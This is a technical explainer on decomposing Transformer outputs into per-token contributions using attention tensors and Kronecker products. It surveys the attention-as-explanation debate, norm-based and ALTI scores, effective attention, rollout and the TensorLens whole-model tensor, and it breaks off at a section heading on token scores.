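# Tensor decomposition of attention matrices for explaining Transformer outputs

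## Attention matrices, contributions and what makes an explanation faithful

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) and produces a prediction, such as the next word or a class label. It contains attention matrices, which are tables of weights that set how much each position in the sequence takes from every other position. These tables look readable at first sight, and researchers who ask why a model made a particular prediction have often started with them. Tensor decomposition of attention matrices combines the tables with the model's other weights and rewrites the output for a given input as a sum, in which every term belongs to an input token or to some component of the network. If a classifier scores a film review, for example, the sum shows how much of the score came through the word "dull" and how much through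 "but".

### The parts of a Transformer

The first step replaces each token with a vector of $D$ numbers, its channels. Stacked as rows, the vectors of $L$ tokens form an $L \times D$ matrix $X$. An attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for that pair. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights: it exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, gives the formula

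$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $d$ is the length of a query. (Without the division, scores tend to grow with $d$ until softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position, and the training signal through it dies away.) $A$ is the attention matrix, and its row $i$ holds the shares that position $i$ takes from all positions. In models that write text from left to right, later positions get a weight of zero.

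The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the mixture back to $D$ channels:

$$\mathrm{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

In this formula, $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes positions, while the value-output map $W_V W_O$ multiplies it from the right and mixes channels. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small Transformers on this separation between where a head takes information from and what it does with it. However, $A$ itself depends on $X$ through the queries and keys, so the formula is linear in $X$ only if we hold $A$ fixed at its value for this input.

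An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. This is usually described as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives the same output.

The layer then adds this sum to the residual stream, the running vector that each position carries through the network. The feed-forward layer that follows also adds its output to the residual stream. For each position separately, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple curve called the activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. Normalization steps keep the vectors at a steady size by subtracting the mean of a position's channels, dividing by their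 standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. The model then takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each possible next token or class. Each result is a logit, the score for that token or class before a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a model normalizes only each layer's input, the stream at any depth is exactly the original token vector plus every layer's output so far. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses as its standard case a layout that normalizes after each addition, which rescales everything already in the stream, so the plain sum is no longer exact.

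### Tensors and the Kronecker product

A vector is an array with one index, and a matrix is an array with two. Here, "tensor" means an array with more than two, though Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, also counts vectors and matrices as tensors, as mathematicians do. A tensor describing an attention head needs four indices, because each channel of each input token can affect each channel of each output position.

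The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, builds such an object out of two matrices. It replaces every entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Take a head with two tokens and two channels:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

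Write $X$ out as one long column, first token first: $(1, 2, 3, 1)$. The head's whole action on that column is then a single matrix,

$$A \otimes W^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying gives $(2, 8, 4, 11)$, the same four numbers as $AXW$. Atad and colleagues stack the columns of $X$ where this example stacks the rows, and so write $W^{\top} \otimes A$; the entries are the same in a different order.

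The bottom row produces the second channel at the second position as $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2) + (2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1) = 4 + 7 = 11$. The first token contributed 4 and the second contributed 7, although the head gave each an attention weight of one half.

The same sixteen numbers, folded back into an array with four indices (output position, output channel, input position, input channel), are this head's attention tensor. A real attention tensor has $L^2 D^2$ entries, which is a trillion for a thousand tokens and a thousand channels, so in practice people keep it in factored form or compute only the slices they need.

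### Two meanings of "decomposition"

Decomposition can mean splitting one computation into additive terms, as in writing 11 as 4 + 7. Such a split is exact and applies to a single input.

In linear algebra, "decomposition" has an older meaning, which is factoring an array into simpler pieces. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, each scaled by a singular value. Dropping the terms with small singular values leaves a low-rank approximation, and Taylor cites the theorem that no other matrix of that rank is closer to the original. The Tucker decomposition extends this to tensors, using a small core tensor and one basis matrix per index. *Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) factors a model's attention weights this way to reduce the number of parameters, by up to nine times at comparable accuracy. It does not explain the model's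 outputs. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a singular value decomposition is also a sum, but its terms correspond to directions in the space of channels, and working out a token's share of a prediction from them takes further work.

### The dispute over raw attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions on their own, without being combined with anything else. They used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that explanatory weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions.

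Neither held up well. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. For each text, the researchers then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The difference was often close to the maximum the measure allows. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. The exceptions were chiefly hospital summaries of diabetic patients, where a few telltale words determine the answer and shifting the weights did change it.

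In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but doubted the search. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had put in weights by hand, separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings can produce the same output. They argued that the fairer test was to train a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

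Such rivals exist. One had very different attention but matched the original on film reviews, with an F1 score (a standard measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905 against 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights of both models to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and only 0.700 with the rival's. Results were similar on two of the other three datasets, but on the third, about types of anemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones.

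So the two papers are less opposed than their titles. Both found alternative weights that barely change the predictions. The reply adds good evidence that learned weights carry information about which words matter, which is a weaker claim than that the weights drive the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the remaining disagreement to whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what the model did.

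Raw attention weights are probably even worse explanations in Transformers, which neither experiment used. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention grows more diffuse in deeper layers, as each position's vector comes to hold a mixture of many tokens, so a large weight on position 5 in layer 10 need not mean that the fifth word mattered. (Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, is one attempt to correct for this.) *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) partly solves the problem of alternative weights by removing from $A$ the part that has no influence on the mixed vectors. What remains is the same for any two attention matrices that produce the same mixture, so the weights are unique, but this doesn't make them measures of importance.

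*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that attention is a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses, but that only intervening on the model can show which patterns drive its behaviour. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists the question as open.

### Contribution and causal effect

In the earlier two-token example, the head's output was 11, and the first token's contribution, meaning its share in an additive decomposition of the computation that took place, was 4. If we delete that token and run the head again, the second position can attend only to itself, so its weight rises from one half to 1 and the output becomes 14.

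The causal effect of a token or component is the change in the output when someone removes or replaces it and reruns the model. Deleting the first token raises the output by 3, even though its contribution was +4. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the contribution uses the original attention weights, while deleting the token makes softmax recompute them.

A component can also have a large contribution but almost no causal effect on its own. Kadem and Zheng describe two components that do the same job. Removing either one changes little because the other is still there, but removing both changes a lot. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count confusing contribution with causal effect among the main ways people misread attribution scores in high-stakes settings.

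### Why adding up is not enough

An additive decomposition is complete if its contributions, plus any constant bias term, sum exactly to the output. Sarpong and Commey define completeness relative to a reference input $x'$, requiring the contributions to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the model's output on the actual input minus its output on the reference.

Completeness is a weak guarantee because it only requires the contributions to sum to the output. Suppose a logit is 10 and the input has two tokens. Then $10 = 7 + 3$ and $10 = 100 - 90$ are both complete, as is $10 = c + (10 - c)$ for any $c$. In the first split both tokens support the prediction, while in the second one token's contribution nearly cancels the other's. A person could write down either split without looking at the model.

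Real methods derive their split from the computation, which rules out most of this freedom. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients is a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference point to the input. It gives each factor one half if the reference is $(0, 0)$, but gives the first factor 0 and the second 1 if the reference is $(1, 0)$. Both splits add up to the output of 1.

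Attention contains many products like this, because a head multiplies a value by a weight that also depends on the tokens. A decomposition that holds $A$ fixed credits the entire product to the token that supplied the value, and gives the tokens whose queries and keys determine the weight no credit for their effect on it. This convention may well be sensible, but the contributions would add up to the correct output even if it were not.

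Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for a graded standard because explanations may never meet a yes-or-no one. Researchers mostly measure faithfulness by comparing contributions with causal effects, for instance by hiding tokens in the order of their scores and recording how the prediction changes. Even exact contributions can fail such a test. In the two-token head, the contributions of 4 and 7 are exact, but they would fail a test that expects the output to fall when the first token is hidden.

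## Splitting one attention layer into contributions from tokens and heads

For a single head, the Kronecker product of the attention matrix and the value-output map gives every token's contribution to every position. The same form applies to a whole layer of heads. Let $\mathrm{vec}(X)$ be the vector formed by stacking the columns of $X$, so that it lists the first channel of every token, then the second, and so on.

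### The layer as one tensor

Write $A_h$ for the attention matrix of head $h$ and $W_h = W_{V,h}W_{O,h}$ for its value-output map. Channel $c$ of the head's output, listed over all positions, is

$$\sum_{b} W_h[b,c]\; A_h\, X[:,b]$$

where $X[:,b]$ is channel $b$ of the input. The attention matrix mixes each input channel across positions, and the value-output map sets how much of each mixed channel goes into channel $c$. The large matrix therefore consists of $D \times D$ blocks, and the block that leads from channel $b$ to channel $c$ is $A_h$ times the single number $W_h[b,c]$. That is the Kronecker product $W_h^{\top} \otimes A_h$. Since the heads' outputs add up, their matrices do too:

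$$\mathrm{vec}(\mathrm{Attn}(X)) = \left(\sum_h (W_{V,h}W_{O,h})^{\top} \otimes A_h\right)\mathrm{vec}(X)$$

Elhage and colleagues reach an equivalent expression. They omit biases, which makes little difference here. Each row of $A_h$ sums to 1, so a bias on the value vectors adds the same constant vector at every position, whatever the attention weights are.

Folded back into four indices, the layer's attention tensor has the entries

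$$T[i,c,j,b] = \sum_h A_h[i,j]\; W_h[b,c]$$

For a fixed pair of positions $i$ and $j$, this is a $D \times D$ matrix, whereas an ordinary attention matrix has one number for each pair.

In general, we can't describe the whole layer with a single $L \times L$ attention matrix. We can if all the heads share the same attention matrix, because $A$ then factors out of the sum, or if they all share the same value-output map. Suppose instead that at position 2 one head attends only to token 1 and copies its first channel, while another attends only to token 2 and copies its second channel. A single head with weights $a$ and $1-a$ and map $W$ would need $aW = \mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $(1-a)W = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, where $\mathrm{diag}$ lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. No $W$ satisfies both equations, since neither diagonal matrix is a multiple of the other.

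The identity also splits the layer's output by token and head. At output position $i$, token $j$ contributes the vector $A_h[i,j]\,x_jW_h$ through head $h$. In a grid of these vectors with one row per token and one column per head, each row sums to the token's total contribution to that position, and each column sums to the head's output there. The whole grid sums to the layer's output at that position, apart from the constant bias.

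### A large weight with a small contribution

Take one head and two tokens, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. The query at the second position gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the value-output map is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 2)$, so it shrinks the first channel and doubles the second. The two contributions are

$$0.9 \cdot (0.1,\, 0) = (0.09,\, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \cdot (0,\, 2) = (0,\, 0.2)$$

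The first token has nine times the attention weight of the second but contributes less than half as much.

The residual stream adds the second token's own vector, $(0, 1)$, giving $(0.09, 1.2)$ at that position. If the model computes a logit by taking the dot product with $(1, 1)$, the logit is 1.29, with 0.09 from the first token and 1.20 from the second. Of the second token's 1.20, 1.00 came through the residual stream and 0.20 through the head. Someone looking only at the attention matrix would attribute 90% of the head's output to the first token, which accounts for 7% of the logit.

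### Reducing vectors to scores

In the last layer, the readout vector turns each contribution into one number. Earlier layers have no such vector, because their output passes through more layers before the readout. Researchers who wanted to draw token-by-token maps for every layer therefore needed another way to reduce each contribution vector to a score.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, scored token $j$ at position $i$ by the Euclidean norm of its weighted vector, $\lVert A_h[i,j]\,x_jW_h\rVert$, where the transformed vector $x_jW_h$ includes the value bias. They applied this score to BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Before weighting, the vectors' lengths varied by about 22% around their mean within an average head, which is enough to make the scores diverge from the attention weights.

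The difference was clearest for the separator marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Kevin Clark and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that many heads give this marker very large weights, and guessed that a head does so when it has nothing useful to add. The norms support that guess. The separator's weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not noticeably smaller.

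A norm used as a score has no sign, so $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ both score 3 although they cancel. Norms also don't add up to the norm of the output, so the scores lose completeness even though the vectors still sum exactly to the output.

### The residual stream and normalization

In the two-token example, most of the second token's contribution came through the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how general this is. Including the residual stream is easy, because it only adds $x_i$ to what token $i$ contributes to its own position. Normalization takes more care because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the contributions together. They compute that standard deviation once from the complete vector $y$ and apply it to every part:

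$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean over channels, $s$ the standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplication channel by channel. The sum is exact. In the example (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$), normalizing $(0.09, 1.2)$ gives $(-1, 1)$, which splits into about $(0.08, -0.08)$ from the first token and $(-1.08, 1.08)$ from the second. Subtracting the mean gives the first token a negative entry in the second channel, where its contribution was zero before normalization.

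They then calculated a mixing ratio for every position: the length of everything that came from other tokens, divided by that length plus the length of what came from the token itself. In the example, before normalization, the ratio is $0.09/(0.09 + 1.20)$, or 7%. The averages for BERT and for RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training procedure, depend heavily on how much of the layer the measure includes:

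| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, with vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and residual, assumed equal | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A typical position in a typical layer therefore keeps most of what it had and takes in only a little from other positions. But the last measure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, and its average was higher in shallow models, at 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this limited mixing is why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns without much loss of performance.

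Length is still a crude score after these corrections, for two reasons that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) give in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. The contribution vectors point in varied directions, particularly in early layers, so a long one may do little to determine the output vector. A few channels in these models also take extreme values, which dominate a Euclidean norm because it squares them.

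Their method, ALTI, instead asks how close each contribution $T_j$ is to the output $y$ of the attention block, where the block includes the residual stream and normalization. It measures closeness with the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up absolute values without squaring them:

$$c_j = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k\rVert_1\right)}$$

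In the running example without normalization, $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is 1.29. The first token's vector is 1.20 from the output, and the second's is 0.09. Subtracting these distances from 1.29 gives 0.09 and 1.20, or shares of 7% and 93%. These match the shares of the logit only because every number in the example is positive and each token has its own channel.

Unlike norms, ALTI takes the direction of each contribution into account. In any one channel, a contribution between zero and the output counts in full, one that overshoots the output counts for less, and one with the opposite sign counts against the token. If the total over all channels is negative, the token's score is set to zero, so a token that strongly opposed the output gets the same score as one that contributed nothing.

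Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), instead intervenes inside the layer. It sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the output of the whole layer changes, so its score is a causal effect rather than a term in a sum.

### Feed-forward blocks

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, but it can still affect which tokens matter. The vector it receives already holds contributions from many tokens, and the layer can strengthen some of them and weaken others. It also contains about two thirds of a typical layer's parameters. Its output is hard to split into contributions from each token because of the activation function $g$, since $g(3 - 2)$ does not generally equal $g(3) + g(-2)$.

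In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) solve this with integrated gradients, using zero as the reference point. Say that token $j$ supplies $z_j$ to a neuron and that the total is $z$. The activation functions in question satisfy $g(0) = 0$, and the integral along the straight line from zero then has a simple value:

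$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(tz)\,dt = z_j\,\frac{g(z)}{z}$$

Each token gets a share of the neuron's output in proportion to what it supplied, and the shares add up to $g(z)$. If the activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, inputs of 3 and −2 produce an output of 1, which splits into 3 and −2. Inputs of 2 and −3 produce an output of 0, and both tokens get zero. Here the second token's contribution again differs from its causal effect, because without that token the neuron would have produced 2.

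This completes the layer, whose output is now an exact sum of one vector per input token plus a bias. To find out how much each extra part matters, the researchers compared the maps of token scores before and after including it, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. On average, the feed-forward step changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, an early model that writes text from left to right. Normalization changed it more, by 0.27 and 0.38. Some of the feed-forward effects made linguistic sense, such as stronger links between the pieces of one word or between the words of a fixed expression, but the residual stream and the normalization around the feed-forward step partly cancelled its effects. All the models were small by current standards (the two that write text have 117 and 125 million parameters), so the averages may not hold for larger ones.

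### Removing attention that has no effect

The contributions above use the attention weights that the model computed. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights and found that very different ones can lead to nearly the same prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues later proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that such alternatives must exist when the input is long enough.

Let $T = XW_VW_O$, so that row $j$ of $T$ is the transformed vector of token $j$ and the head's output is $AT$. $T$ has $L$ rows, but its rank can't exceed the length of a value vector, which is 64 in BERT-base. With more than 64 tokens, some weighted combination of the rows of $T$, with weights that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. Adding those weights to a row of $A$ doesn't change the output. The new row must still sum to 1, so the added weights must sum to zero, and this extra constraint raises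 the threshold to more than 65 tokens. The new row must also stay positive, which it does if the added weights are small enough, because softmax never produces an exact zero. An attention matrix for a sequence of more than 65 tokens is therefore not identifiable in BERT-base, meaning that we can't recover it from the head's output.

In a head with three tokens and a single channel, different attention weights can produce the same output. If the transformed vectors are $1$, $0$ and $-1$, the weights $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and $(0.975, 0.02, 0.005)$ both give an output of 0.97.

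Brunner and colleagues propose removing the ineffective part by projecting each row of $A$ onto the space of row vectors that give zero when multiplied by $T$, then subtracting the projection. The result, called the *effective attention*, produces the same output as the original weights, and all weights that produce that output have the same effective attention. In the three-token head, both sets of weights reduce to $(0.485, 0, -0.485)$.

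For BERT inputs shorter than 64 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical, and the correlation between them fell as inputs got longer. Raw attention peaked on the separator marker in the middle layers, but effective attention did not. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using vector lengths, so two quite different calculations indicate that most of the attention to the separator has no effect.

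The example also shows the drawback of effective attention: its weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues left open how to interpret such weights, but suggested that their signs might carry information. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher try to turn the weights back into probabilities by appending a column of ones to $T$ before projecting. This forces every row of the result to sum to 1, and they offer a proof that no weight can be negative. They call the result *efficient attention*.

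The proof can't be right. Naim and Asher's projection gives weights of about $(0.818, 0.333, -0.152)$ for the three-token head. These weights sum to 1, produce the output 0.97 and satisfy every condition the proof assumes, but one is negative. So efficient attention isn't always a probability distribution, and Naim and Asher's claimed advantage over the earlier version was that it is.

The experiments used the recurrent and feed-forward models with one attention layer from the earlier dispute, on four text classification datasets. They did not test Transformers. The first experiment replaced the original weights with efficient ones, and the predictions stayed almost the same, with a typical difference of 0.02 to 0.03. The algebra guarantees this up to rounding, so this experiment mainly checks the implementation.

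The second experiment compared the original weights with the rival weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. Naim and Asher report that the two reduce to nearly the same efficient attention, but their figures are mixed. The distance between the two efficient matrices, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum), was 0.15 for news articles, 0.29 and 0.33 for two sets of film reviews, and 0.70 for the newsgroup posts. There is no theoretical reason to expect zero, because two attention matrices have the same efficient version if they produce the same mixed vectors, whereas the rival weights were trained only to produce the same predictions, and many different mixed vectors can lead to the same prediction.

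In the third experiment, the researchers replaced $A$ with $1 - A$, and the predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.18, compared with at most 0.005 on the same measure in the first experiment. This shows that changing the effective part can change the output. But the rows of $1 - A$ sum to the number of tokens minus one, so unless they were rescaled, part of the shift may come from larger vectors rather than a different pattern.

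How much non-identifiability matters depends on which alternative attention weights one allows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head could have produced in the step that computes attention weights. This restriction is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand, and it leaves fewer alternatives than allowing any weights that give the same output.

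In the running example, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 have no ineffective part to remove because the transformed vectors, $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, are linearly independent. Effective attention therefore still puts 90% on the token that contributes less. Correcting this requires multiplying each weight by its transformed vector.

### What rollout leaves out

To explain a prediction, the layers have to be combined. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout for this purpose. For every layer $\ell$ they average the attention matrices of all heads into $\bar{A}_\ell$, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual stream, and multiply the results:

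$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_N \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. An entry of $R$ adds up all the paths from one input token to one final position, and each path counts as the product of the weights along it. This is cheap and needs nothing but attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema found that it agreed better with the effect of blanking out words than raw attention did in the later layers of a small model. They also warned that it rests on many simplifying assumptions.

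We can see the effect of those assumptions by giving the running example a second, identical layer without normalization, in which the first position attends only to itself. Rollout assigns 70% of the second position to the first token. Multiplying out the actual vectors with the same attention weights gives a logit of 1.63, of which the first token contributes 0.19, or 12%. Rollout omits the value-output maps, which shrink the first token's channel and double the second's. It also weights attention and the residual stream equally, whereas the mixing ratios measured in BERT were far below one half.

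In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) kept the multiplication but replaced the attention matrices with maps of vector lengths. They extended the 2021 method of Kobayashi and colleagues to include the second residual connection and normalization, which surround the feed-forward layer. They left out the feed-forward layer itself, although its output still affects the standard deviation used in the second normalization. They evaluated their results against the length of the gradient multiplied by the input vector.

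On film reviews, ordinary rollout had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with this benchmark, while vector lengths with the actual residual reached 0.73. Adding only the first normalization lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding both raised it to 0.77. The pattern was similar on two other datasets. Including more of the layer therefore doesn't always improve the result, perhaps because the two normalizations partly undo each other and including only one distorts the map. The benchmark is itself an attribution method and also lacks signs, so it can't reveal errors that come from ignoring them.

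Averaging attention matrices across heads can hide the fact that the heads' contributions cancel. Suppose two heads have the same attention matrix $A$, which puts all its weight on token 1, but one has the value-output map $I$ and the other has $-I$. The first adds $x_1$ and the second adds $-x_1$, so together they contribute nothing. The two terms also cancel in the layer's tensor, since $I \otimes A + (-I) \otimes A = 0$. But the averaged attention matrix still has a weight of 1 on token 1, and rollout carries that weight to the next layer.

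GlobEnc and ALTI avoid this error within a layer because they add up the heads' vectors before reducing the sum to a score, but the same error can still occur between layers. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let every position attend only to token 1 in two successive layers, with the maps $I$ and $-\tfrac12 I$ and no normalization. The first layer turns position 1 into $2x_1$ and position 2 into $x_1 + x_2$. The second layer subtracts $x_1$ from both, which leaves $x_2$ at position 2. The first token's contribution there is zero, but multiplying the maps of vector lengths assigns it 71%, because a later layer can't subtract anything from vectors that have already been reduced to lengths.

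Researchers still use rollout, but usually make narrower claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies the head-averaged version to regression models and states that its results describe propagation through attention, not the exact course of the hidden vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout on an image classifier and notes that it gives the same map for every class. This is because the formula has no readout vector. Computing contributions to a particular logit requires keeping the vectors until the readout, which Atad and colleagues do for all layers at once by combining the full tensors.

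## Writing the whole Transformer as one tensor

Attention tensors keep every channel, so multiplying them across layers preserves the cancellations that maps of token scores lose. The multiplication requires a matrix for every step of the network, each acting on the stacked column $\mathrm{vec}(X)$. Attention already has one, $\sum_h W_h^{\top} \otimes A_h$, which Atad and colleagues call $\mathcal{A}$. They add matrices for normalization, the feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

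These matrices contain numbers that the model computed for one particular input. The model runs once on $X$, and its attention weights, normalization scales and activation gates then stay fixed at the values they took. This frozen forward pass is linear apart from constant bias terms.

### A matrix for every step

Most of normalization is linear to begin with. Subtracting the mean of a position's channels amounts to multiplying by $I_D - \tfrac1D\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $D$ ones, and the learned scale $\gamma$ multiplies each channel by a fixed number. The exception is the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If we hold $\sigma$ at its observed value for each position, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, normalization becomes

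$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\left(I_D - \tfrac1D\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\right]^{\top} \otimes \mathrm{diag}(1/\sigma)$$

The activation function $\phi$ acts on one number at a time, the input $z$ to a neuron. Atad and colleagues replace it with multiplying $z$ by a gate, the ratio $\phi(z)/z$. GELU, a smooth activation function common in Transformers, turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, so the gates are 0.84 and 0.16. At $z = 0$ the ratio is undefined, but for GELU it approaches one half. Kobayashi and colleagues arrived at the same ratio through integrated gradients.

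Each neuron has its own gate at each position. Listed along the diagonal of a large matrix $\Psi$, the gates connect the two weight matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ of the feed-forward layer:

$$\mathcal{M} = (M_2^{\top} \otimes I_L)\,\Psi\,(M_1^{\top} \otimes I_L)$$

$\Psi$ is generally not a Kronecker product, because that would require every position to have the same pattern of gates up to a scale factor.

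A tangent line could also make $\phi$ linear at a given point, since it too passes through $(z, \phi(z))$. For GELU at $z = 1$, the tangent has slope 1.08 and intercept −0.24, which sum to 0.84, the same output as the gate. A token that supplied all of $z$ would receive 0.84 under the gate but 1.08 under the tangent, with −0.24 left over as a bias. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the gate for simplicity and did not derive it as the best approximation.

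Nothing in the residual stream has to be frozen. If a sublayer has the matrix $\mathcal{G}$, then the sublayer with its input added to its output has the matrix $\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{G}$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the identity matrix with $LD$ rows.

### Blocks, layers and biases

A block consists of one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. When normalization follows each addition (the post-norm layout), block $n$ has the matrix

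$$\mathcal{T}^n = \mathcal{L}_2^n\,(\mathcal{M}^n + \mathcal{I})\,\mathcal{L}_1^n\,(\mathcal{A}^n + \mathcal{I})$$

The factors act from right to left: attention with its residual, normalization, the feed-forward layer with its residual, and normalization again. In the pre-norm layout, which normalizes only the input to each sublayer, each normalization moves inside the brackets. Leaving out the block number, the matrix is

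$$(\mathcal{M}\mathcal{L}_2 + \mathcal{I})\,(\mathcal{A}\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{I})$$

Here the identity terms carry the residual stream past the normalization unchanged. Pre-norm models usually normalize again before the readout, which adds another $\mathcal{L}$ to the left of the whole product.

The matrix for all $N$ blocks is their product, with later blocks on the left:

$$\mathcal{T}_X = \mathcal{T}^N \cdots \mathcal{T}^2\,\mathcal{T}^1, \qquad \mathrm{vec}(F(X)) = \mathcal{T}_X\,\mathrm{vec}(X) + b_X$$

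$F(X)$ is the model's final set of vectors, and the subscript on $\mathcal{T}_X$ shows that the matrix depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues had already written two-layer attention-only models this way. Including the other matrices extends the product to a complete Transformer.

The vector $b_X$ collects all the biases. Every layer adds some, and the later layers transform what the earlier ones added. Working through a post-norm block gives

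$$b^n = \beta_2 + \mathcal{L}_2\big(b_{\mathrm{FFN}} + (\mathcal{M} + \mathcal{I})(\beta_1 + \mathcal{L}_1 b_{\mathrm{attn}})\big)$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the learned shifts of the two normalizations. The appendix to *TensorLens* prints $\mathcal{M}$ in place of $\mathcal{M} + \mathcal{I}$, which drops the part of the bias that travels along the residual stream. This looks like a slip in the formula, and it doesn't affect $\mathcal{T}_X$. The biases on queries and keys don't appear because they only influence the attention weights, which are fixed.

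The model's bias parameters are the same for every input, but $b_X$ varies with the input because the frozen matrices of the later layers act on it. It belongs to no token, so a complete account of an output has to include it as a separate term.

### Three ways to get token scores

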